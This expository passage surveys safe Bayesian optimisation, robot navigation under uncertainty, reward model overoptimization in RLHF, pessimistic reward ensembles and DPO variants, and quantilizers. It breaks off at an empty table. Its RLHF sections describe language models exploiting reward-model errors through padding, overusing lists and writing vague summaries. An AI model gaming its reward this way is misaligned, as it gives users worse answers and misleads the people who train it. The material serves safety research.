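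In later experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a different controller, measured performance by how closely the drone followed its target, and at first treated good performance as proof of safety. The algorithm moved towards more and more aggressive settings, which amplified measurement noise, until the drone crashed badly and the researchers stopped the run. The guarantee only covers the safety measure the algorithm is given, and tracking performance was a poor proxy for safety. When the researchers added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's rotation, the algorithm explored without breaking it.

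In another test, the drone flew in a circle with a one-metre radius. The algorithm used what it had learned at 1 metre per second to find safe settings for higher speeds, up to 1.8 metres per second. If it had no certified setting for a speed, it could stop and prompt an expert for input.

Both sets of flights used a fixed multiplier of 2 instead of the theorem's multiplier, so they show only that a rule of thumb worked on one drone. Thirty flights without a failure are weak evidence about rare failures. If the flights were independent, a failure rate of nearly 10% per flight would still produce no failures in thirty flights about one time in twenty.

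### Later versions

SafeOpt compares its uncertainty about safety with its uncertainty about performance, which is awkward when the two have different units. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduced StageOpt, which avoids the comparison by expanding the safe region first and then looking for the best setting inside it. In simulations, StageOpt expanded the region at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner.

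They also used StageOpt to choose patterns of spinal stimulation that would help a paralysed patient grip. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, it never chose an unsafe pattern, and after around 400 trials its patterns outperformed the physicians' best choice. The method assumes that the patient's responses stay the same throughout, but ten weeks is long enough for some recovery, which may explain part of the late improvement.

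Other changes made the method easier to use. The version used in the drone experiments dropped $L$, which engineers often don't know, and certified any setting whose Gaussian-process lower bound was above the threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that this version is still safe if the margins are valid, but could no longer show that it explores the whole reachable set. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) also does without $L$. When its algorithm explores, it picks the trial that should reveal most about whether some uncertified setting is safe, and Bottero, Luis and colleagues proved that it eventually certifies everything it can safely learn about.

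SafeOpt also has to check every point on a grid, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (Zagorowska, König and colleagues, 2023) replaces the grid with a series of optimisation problems. On an industrial positioning machine, this version tracked its target 30% better than a leading safe-learning method and needed about a seventh of the computation of methods that search a grid.

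### When the smoothness bound is a guess

All of these guarantees depend on knowing how quickly safety can change. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the engineers assume a maximum change of 0.5 per unit when the true maximum is 1. From the lower bound of 0.2 at position 0.3, the algorithm then certifies every position up to 0.7 as safe, including half of the unsafe gap. If they assume 2 per unit, it certifies positions only up to 0.4 and moves forward in smaller steps.

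The norm is much harder to judge than a slope. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) surveyed what is known about it and found no way to get a usable limit from what engineers typically know. Every implementation they knew of had replaced the proper multiplier with a rule-of-thumb value such as 2, 3 or 4, though a function with a norm of 10 needs a multiplier above 10.

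They measured the consequences on 100 artificial functions with a norm of exactly 10, running each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function. When SafeOpt used a proper multiplier, they set the permitted chance of failure at 1%. The last column gives the quality of the setting found, where 100% is the best possible and 0% is only just safe.

| Version | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final quality |
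|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

In the second row, the average failure rate of 0.859% is below the 1% limit, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, and on the worst one 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe. The average can therefore mislead an engineer, who has only one machine and can't tell in advance whether it resembles the worst function.

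With the correct limit, no run was unsafe, but in almost a third of them SafeOpt never started exploring because its margins were too wide to certify anything new as safe. Doubling the limit raised that share to more than two thirds.

LoSBO, in the last row, is Fiedler and colleagues' own proposal. It certifies a setting $x'$ after a measurement $y$ at $x$ if

$$y - E - L\,|x - x'| \ge 0$$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error. For example, with $L = 1$ and $E = 0.05$, a reading of 0.35 certifies everything within 0.3 units. The Gaussian process now only chooses among certified settings, so a bad model can waste trials but can't cause an unsafe one. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, safety is certain and not just very probable. LoSBO has no proof that it explores everything it could, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect there are unusual cases where it would not.

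In the comparison, LoSBO used a correct $L$, calculated from the test function itself. Researchers disagree about whether engineers can get one for a real machine. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that a slope limit can come from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. They conclude that nobody can currently ensure that methods relying on a norm limit are safe in practice. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) replies that slopes are about as hard to estimate as norms. It builds on *PACSBO* (2024), which dropped the requirement to know a norm limit in advance. The newer method deliberately over-estimates the norm from the data and comes with a proof of safety.

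Estimating either number from data is circular, because the trials that supply the data have to be safe already. The function may also look smooth in a few measurements near the starting point but drop steeply a little further on. Any proof that rules this out has to assume something about how the function behaves where nobody has measured it.

### Crossing gaps and surviving slips

SafeOpt stops at a gap because it treats each trial as a single event that is either safe or unsafe. But a robot with bad settings often takes a second or two to fail. GoSafe, which Baumann and colleagues published in 2021, uses this delay. It first learns which states a backup controller can recover the robot from. It can then try an uncertified setting beyond the gap, monitor the robot during the trial and switch to the backup before recovery becomes impossible. Under suitable conditions, it finds the best safe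 setting wherever it lies, including at position 0.9 in the example.

Switching to a backup controller only works if harm develops slowly enough to interrupt. The backup can steady a drone that begins to wobble, but if a stimulation pattern causes pain the moment it starts, the switch comes too late to prevent it.

A robot exploring unfamiliar ground has the additional problem that it may not end up where it meant to go. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, give the example of a rover that skids on an unknown surface. Their method accepts a new location only if it meets three conditions:

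- The location itself is safe, according to a pessimistic estimate from a Gaussian process.
- The robot can get back to ground it already trusts, whatever slips happen on the way.
- Every place where the robot might end up while trying to reach the location is also safe and allows a return.

Suppose a rover could cross a ledge that is safe to stand on, but there is a 2% chance that it will slide into a crater on the way. An algorithm that ignores slips would send it across. Shinde and colleagues' method rejects the ledge unless there is a route with no known chance of leaving the safe region. The method must be given the probability of each slip in advance, but not which ground is safe. For continuous spaces, it no longer requires that the robot be able to return, so the robot should still stay safe at every moment but may get stuck.

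These conditions shrink the permitted region. If slips are common enough, it may not extend beyond the starting area, and the robot will stay there.

### The freezing robot

*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem. A robot moving through a crowd predicts where each person will walk, finds that every path forward might lead to a collision, and stops or makes pointless detours. People cross the same space without difficulty, so a usable path normally exists.

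A cautious robot may get stuck because it predicts people's movements poorly. Suppose a person walks towards a robot in a corridor 3 metres wide, and the standard deviation of the robot's estimate of their sideways position grows by 0.25 metres per second. After three seconds, the 95% range is about 2.9 metres wide and nearly fills the corridor, so a robot that avoids the whole range has no room to pass. A better model of how people walk would shrink the range and let the robot through.

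That remedy fails when the corridor is busier. Suppose three people walk towards the robot side by side, each half a metre wide and evenly spaced. They leave four gaps of 37.5 centimetres, and the robot is 60 centimetres wide. Even if it knew exactly where each of them was heading, it would find no way through, because it treats their paths as fixed. In practice, the person nearest the wall would see the robot coming and need to move over by only about 25 centimetres to let it past. Trautman and Krause argued that people get through crowds by making room for each other, so neither the individual predictions nor their uncertainty is the main cause of freezing.

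Their solution was to predict everyone's path jointly, including the robot's. The model uses a Gaussian process to represent the likely path of each person and of the robot. It multiplies the probabilities together and sharply reduces the probability of any combination in which two paths come too close. In the most probable combinations, everyone adjusts a little, and the robot follows its path from the most probable one. On recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, the robot's planned paths were about as good as the pedestrians' own, or better. A planner that only reduced its uncertainty about each person remained far too cautious.

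With the cooperative model, the robot stops planning for people who walk straight ahead regardless, as someone looking at a phone may do. The pedestrians in the recordings were also making room for other people, and pedestrians may make less room for a robot. Without the model, anyone can stop the robot by standing in its way, but using it may lead the robot to keep going towards a person who has no intention of moving.

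## Language models trained on uncertain reward scores

Offline learning involves uncertainty about how the world responds, and SafeOpt deals with uncertainty about which settings are safe. Sometimes the reward may also be wrong, and then the plausible set has to contain reward functions. Companies that train language models usually face this uncertainty about the reward, because they train on scores from another model that learned from people's judgements. The problem is simplest for a robot whose reward somebody wrote by hand.

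### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She checks her reward function on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. She never thought of lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it. When the robot encounters lava, it maximises her reward by driving straight in.

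They propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wanted. She presumably chose it because it produced good behaviour on her training maps. If $w$ stands for the intended reward and $\tilde w$ for the written one, the model is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\big(k \cdot \text{average intended reward } w \text{ of the behaviour that } \tilde w \text{ produces in training}\big)$$

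where $k$ is larger for a more careful designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for every candidate $w$. Rewards that penalise lava and rewards that ignore it produce the same behaviour on maps without lava, so Alice's choice is no evidence for either.

The robot then samples some candidate rewards and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. Suppose the target is worth 10 points and each cell of dirt subtracts 1. A direct path crosses two cells of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses six cells of dirt. Under the written reward, where lava counts for 0, the direct path scores 8 and the detour 4. If lava could be worth anything from −20 to 20, the direct path scores −12 in the worst case and the detour still scores 4, so the robot takes the detour.

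In simulated grids where 5% of the cells were lava, this robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each terrain. It also avoided lava when it received only 50 raw numbers per cell, with no lava indicator. It did worse when the designer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

Comparing worst cases also requires a zero point for each reward. Suppose one plausible reward gives action A 5 points and action B 4, and another gives A 1 point and B 2. Measured relative to B, A scores 1 or −1 and B scores 0, so maximin picks B. If the rewards are measured relative to A instead, maximin picks A. The reference option therefore acts as the fallback. If the reference is the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by using typical behaviour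 on the training maps as the reference, though they expect the right choice to vary between situations.

The robot also avoids good things it hasn't seen before, such as a giant pot of gold, and they suggest that it ask the designer about such things. The candidate rewards must also include something close to the true reward. If the robot describes terrain only by its colour values and considers only weighted sums of those values, probably none of its candidates is right.

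### From comparisons to a score

To get a reward for a language model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, so that

$$P(\text{people prefer } b \text{ to } a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(b) - r(a))}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher than the other answer should be chosen 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should be chosen 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

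There are two common ways to optimise against the score. Best-of-$n$ generates $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the language model itself, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage and $\beta$, sometimes called the temperature, sets the price of moving away from it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the penalty is there because the policy may otherwise exploit the reward model's errors.

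### Why quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much harm comes from optimising against an imperfect reward model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

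The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-$n$ that divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.6 nats for 100 answers. These curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

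The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = 2$, with roughly 150 answers, and sampling more than that makes the result worse. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the decline was slower.

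Here is one prompt from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?":

| Answers sampled | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Results for single prompts are noisy, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts. The gold model is itself only a stand-in for people's judgment, and it also rates the pothole above the sponge.

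Random error can't explain the fall in quality. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, then answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average. When quality and noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of quality on average. For quality to fall, the proxy has to be systematically wrong about unusual answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data where longer answers are always better, which keeps rewarding length well after extra length stops helping.

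The KL penalty didn't fix this in their experiments. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though they warn this may depend on the training settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training runs leave the penalty out.

### Taking the worst of several reward models

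The KL penalty takes no account of where the reward model is reliable. An alternative is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the plain average with two pessimistic rules:

$$r_{\min} = \min_i r_i \qquad\qquad r_{\text{var}} = \text{mean}(r_i) - \lambda\,\text{variance}(r_i)$$

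For example, five reward models might score two answers like this, with $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The mean rule picks A, and both pessimistic rules pick B. Taking the minimum prevents overestimation as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer.

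Coste and colleagues used Gao's design with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters and five reward models of 44 million. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the training labels, because human raters disagree about that often. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the gold score did not decline under either pessimistic rule, but it did decline under the mean when labels were noisy. Final scores were about 30% higher than with single reward models when labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced the decline but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance.

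The zero-point problem also arises here, because comparisons only determine differences between scores for the same prompt. Each reward model could add its own constant to its scores for every answer, and the minimum across models would then depend on those arbitrary constants. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) address this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small term in training that pulls scores towards zero.

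### The effective reward

How large should the penalty for disagreement be? There is a neat answer if the uncertainty about an answer's reward is a normal distribution $p$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Imagine an adversary who may replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$, but has to pay $\beta$ for each nat of KL divergence between the two. The effective reward is

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, p)\big\} = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

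This is Maccheroni and colleagues' rule for unknown probabilities, with the KL divergence as the penalty on far-fetched models. The adversary's best move is to multiply the probability of each reward $r$ by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescale. For a normal distribution, this lowers the mean and leaves the variance unchanged. Lowering the mean by $s$ costs $\beta s^2 / 2\sigma^2$, so the adversary minimises

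$$\mu - s + \frac{\beta s^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The minimum is at $s = \sigma^2/\beta$, which gives

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

With a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 1 and a temperature of 0.5, the effective reward is 2. If the standard deviation doubles, the effective reward drops to −1.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula and a Bayesian alternative, which treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that an answer is "optimal" and averages it over the possible rewards. The result is $\beta \ln \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which for a normal distribution is $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$. The Bayesian formula adds a bonus for uncertainty, where the adversarial one subtracts a penalty, because the exponential gives a possible high reward more weight than an equally likely low one. In the example, the Bayesian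 value is 4.

An agent that maximised expected reward minus the KL penalty would use the mean, 3, rather than either formula, because its objective depends on the possible rewards only through their mean. Uncertainty about the reward therefore doesn't justify pessimism by itself. The justification has to be that the optimiser will steer towards errors in the reward much as an adversary would, which Gao's curves suggest.

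The adversary's formula includes Coste's rules as special cases. It approaches the mean over the reward models as $\beta$ grows, because the adversary loses its influence, and the minimum as $\beta$ approaches zero. For a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance, with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

That last equation fits the experiments poorly, so it probably can't replace tuning $\lambda$. Coste and colleagues found that a $\lambda$ of 0.5 worked best for best-of-$n$, but the equation gives a $\lambda$ of 50 for the KL weight of 0.01 they used in reinforcement learning. Hahami and colleagues accept that the adversary's $\beta$ need not equal the KL weight, and suggest that a hand-tuned $\lambda$ may compensate for badly calibrated variances. With five reward models, the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%, even if the distribution is normal.

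The normal formula can also be too pessimistic. When $\beta$ is 0.25, it gives answer A in the table a value of −5, although no reward model scored that answer below −1. The exact expression gives −0.6.

### When every reward model is wrong in the same way

All of these rules depend on disagreement to reveal errors. Write each model's score as

$$r_i = r^* + e + \varepsilon_i$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $e$ is an error that all the models share and $\varepsilon_i$ is the model's own error. The variance across models measures only the $\varepsilon_i$. Suppose a padded answer is truly worth 0, but every model overrates padding by 3 points, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of five scores will average about 2.4. A plain answer truly worth 1, with no shared error, will average about 0.4 and lose.

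Eisenstein and colleagues showed that this happens with real reward models. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each on the same comparisons. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one reward model gave answers high scores, reward models built from a different pretrained model scored those answers much lower, while those built from the same pretrained model tended to overestimate them too.

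Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately. When 3-billion-parameter reward models chose among sampled summaries of Reddit posts, the choices of a single model beat the unoptimised language model 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five models raised this to 87.3% if they shared their pretraining and 90% if they didn't. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so these figures may be too high. The ensembles also did better when judged by a PaLM 2 model, which was independent, but it measured more decline during reinforcement learning. Taking the minimum score did worse overall than the other ways of combining scores.

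Even the most diverse ensemble missed some obvious faults:

- About 8% of the assistant answers in the human comparisons contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half did.
- Summaries doubled in length, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected.
- When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary has less to get wrong.

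The individual reward models had the same faults, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In maximin terms, the true reward was outside the plausible set. These results are a better guide to what ensembles miss than Coste's more favourable ones, because they came from human comparisons and a search for specific faults, while Coste's came from artificial labels and a gold model.

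### Penalising unfamiliar answers

When reward models share an error, comparing their scores can't reveal it, but an answer's distance from the training data might. Several recent methods subtract a larger penalty from the reward the further an answer is from that data.

The version with the clearest guarantee comes from Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. They describe each answer by a list of features $\phi$, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, and choose among answers by

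$$\hat r - q\sqrt{\frac{\phi^\top S\, \phi}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of comparisons, $S$ measures how poorly the data determine each weight, and $q$ sets the confidence level. They prove that this lower confidence bound equals the worst reward over a plausible set of weights. The expected shortfall against the best available answer shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ and depends on coverage of the best answers only. Their model also allows for raters of differing reliability. But if most raters share a bias, such as a liking for lists, more comparisons only make the margin narrower around the wrong reward.

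Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, need no such formula for the reward. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so its squared error serves as the penalty:

$$r_{\text{caution}} = \hat r - \lambda\,(\text{prediction error})^2$$

In their tests, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated 512 answers to each question, and the table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct:

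| Answers ranked by | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH-500 (harder maths) | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The reward model alone had reached 79.3% on GSM8K with fewer answers before declining, so the penalty removed the decline and raised the best score slightly. The network had trained only on GSM8K questions, which makes the gains on the other two tests more impressive. But the last row shows that ignoring the reward and picking the most typical answer worked best on both of those tests. Some of the improvement therefore comes from relying less on a poor reward model. A method that favours typical answers will also tend to pass over correct but unusual ones.

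Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply a similar idea during reinforcement learning. Their reward model compresses each answer to the information that predicts human preference. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model lay far from the starting model's answers in this compressed space. Penalising that distance reduced the exploitation, and the researchers prove that the penalty is a form of pessimism. However, they used GPT-4 to identify the exploiting answers, so the test provides little evidence about faults that GPT-4 would also miss.

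Other work has reduced the computation that ensembles need or built the pessimism into the reward model. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles that share one network resist exploitation better when each member has small trained adjustments throughout the network than when members differ only in the last layer. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to give low scores where it might be exploited. Policies trained on that model did better without a KL penalty than with one.

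### Pessimism without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It uses the fact that the best policy for a reward $r$ under a KL penalty satisfies

$$r(x,a) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt } x$$

so any policy $\pi$ implies a reward, and training can fit that implied reward to the comparisons directly. The implied reward has errors too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

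Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, introduce a pessimistic version called PEPO. They split the comparisons into separate parts, train a cautious form of DPO on each, and combine the resulting policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_L$ by

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(a \mid x) \propto \min_i\; \pi_i(a \mid x)\, e^{-\zeta_i(x)}$$

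where $\zeta_i(x)$ puts the policies' implied rewards for a prompt on a common scale. Ignoring that correction, suppose one policy gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The minimums are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, so the combined policy picks the second answer 60% of the time, although neither policy ranked it first.

In tests on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At their best, the methods compared as follows, with two other pessimistic versions of DPO in the last two columns:

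| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Unlike the guarantees for the other two methods, PEPO's guarantee does not require knowing how the recorded answers were generated. Here the answers came from a mixture of models, including GPT-4. Barla and colleagues report that the gap narrows when the starting model generates the answers itself.

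PEPO provably needs the data to cover only one good policy, as in offline reinforcement learning. The proof assumes finite sets of prompts and answers, and its error bound grows in proportion to the number of possible answers, which is enormous for text. The benchmark results also come from a faster approximation that applies the minimum one token at a time. Splitting the data leaves each policy with fewer comparisons to learn from. Two or three policies were enough, and adding more made the Mistral model worse.

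Best-of-$n$ always returns an answer, even if every candidate has a terrible lower bound. PEPO's exact sampler can reject answers instead. It draws an answer from one policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much less likely the answer is under the other policies. In the three-answer example, it accepts half of its draws. When the policies have little in common, it may reject many draws in a row, and Barla and colleagues suggest that the model could then reply "I do not know". But if all the policies have learned to give the same bad answer a high probability, the sampler will accept it quickly.

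## Quantilizers: choosing at random among the better ordinary actions

The pessimistic reward models in the last section need some sign of where the reward is wrong, such as disagreement between models or an answer unlike the training data. A quantilizer instead relies on the assumption that ordinary behaviour does little hidden harm on average, and it limits how much more likely than usual the agent is to take any ordinary action.

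Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in 2015. MIRI's summary, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and has no reason to care if it causes a crash. An agent that picked at random among the better trades people ordinarily make would earn less but be much less likely to cause a crash.

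### The bound

A quantilizer uses a base distribution $p$, such as the probability that a person would take each action, and a proxy reward $U$. A $q$-quantilizer ranks the actions by $U$ and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution, keeping the actions' relative probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the highest-scoring tenth of what people do. With $q = 1$ the agent imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it takes the highest-scoring action that has nonzero probability under $p$.

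Actions above the cut have their probability multiplied by $1/q$, and actions below it get zero. An action that straddles the cut gets whatever probability remains. If several actions tie there, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shares the remainder among them in proportion to their base probabilities. Either way, no action is more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base. So for any hidden cost $c$ that is never negative,

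$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{p(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[c]$$

where $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution. Suppose one ordinary trade in a million causes a crash that costs a billion dollars, so the average hidden cost of a trade is 1,000 dollars. A 0.1-quantilizer's average hidden cost is then at most 10,000 dollars, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100,000. The proof makes no use of $U$, so the bound holds even if somebody wrote the proxy in order to do damage.

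MIRI presents quantilization as a precise form of satisficing, which means settling for an action that is good enough to meet some threshold. A satisficer might build a maximiser to do its work, since that is a very good way to reach the threshold. A quantilizer would rarely build one if people rarely do.

### The worst case behind the rule

The quantilizer is also the solution to a maximin problem. Suppose an action's true value is $U(a) - c(a)$, where the hidden cost $c$ is unknown but averages at most $k$ under the base distribution. The agent picks its policy $\pi$ to maximise

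$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] \;-\; \max_{c \,\ge\, 0,\;\; \mathbb{E}_p[c] \,\le\, k} \mathbb{E}_\pi[c]$$

Imagine an opponent who chooses the costs. Placing a cost $c(a)$ on an action uses up $p(a)\,c(a)$ of the budget $k$ and costs the agent $\pi(a)\,c(a)$, so each unit of budget does damage $\pi(a)/p(a)$. The opponent therefore spends everything on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor, and the agent's problem becomes

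$$\max_\pi\; \Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - k \max_a \frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}\Big\}$$

A quantilizer with $q = 1/t$ gets the most proxy reward possible for an agent that may multiply no action's probability by more than $t$. It multiplies the probabilities of the best actions by $t$, working down the ranking until the new probabilities add up to one.

With ten equally common actions, proxy values from 1 to 10, and $k = 0.5$, the opponent can assign a loss of 5 to any one action. If that action is among the top three, a quantilizer that picks at random among those three takes it a third of the time, for an average loss of 1.67.

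| Agent picks from | Average proxy value | Worst average hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| the best action | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| top 2 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| top 3 | 9 | 1.67 | 7.33 |
| top 5 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| all ten (imitation) | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Choosing among the top three actions gives the best guarantee, and cuts that fall partway through an action do no better. The best cut depends on $k$. When $k$ is 0.05, the agent should take the best action. At 2 it should choose among the top six, and at 5 it should imitate. At 6 imitation guarantees only −0.5, and every other cut is worse. In Taylor's version of the problem the agent may also abstain, which is worth 0, so it abstains when $k$ is 6.

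A quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring actions, even though one would expect the proxy to be most wrong there. In the example, picking among the second, third and fourth best actions instead has the same worst cost, 1.67, but a lower average proxy value, so it guarantees only 6.33. Skipping the top actions would help if hidden costs were known to be concentrated there, but the plausible set contains every way of spreading the costs, so the rule can't take advantage of such a pattern.

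Someone also has to supply a value for $k$. Auditing ordinary actions will reveal common harms, but an audit of a thousand actions will almost never turn up a one-in-a-million disaster, which adds a whole point to $k$ if it does a million points of damage. *MONA* (2025) lists a related problem in its table of safety methods, that it is hard to assess what counts as "good enough".

### Hidden benefits break the guarantee

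Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked what happens if the hidden part of an action's value can be positive as well. An ordinary action might do some unmeasured good, and that good can conceal harm elsewhere in the average. If the hidden part averages at least $-k$ under the base and never exceeds $b$, the guarantee becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,b$$

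With $b = 1$ in the example, the guarantee for the top three drops from 7.33 to 5, and the agent does better by picking from the top five or six.

Without a limit on hidden benefits, there is no guarantee. If the action with the lowest proxy value has a hidden benefit of 1,000 points and the one with the highest has a hidden harm of 1,000 points, the two cancel for an imitator, who averages 5.5. A quantilizer that picks among the top three never takes the beneficial action and takes the harmful one a third of the time, so it averages about −324. Taylor had raised the same worry about actions with large, unpredictable long-run effects. If many ordinary actions have enormous benefits or harms that roughly cancel overall, a quantilizer may select the harmful actions and exclude the beneficial ones.

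Carey proved that other rules are better when the limits are different. If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either maximising the proxy or imitating, never from anything in between. If neither is limited, only imitation has a guarantee. When actions vary continuously, an agent that maximises a weighted sum of the proxy and resemblance to people may settle on one exact action that the base takes with probability zero, and nothing then limits that action's hidden loss.

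### Three tests on human play

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that an agent could exploit.

| Task | Human runs | Proxy reward | True aim | What the optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
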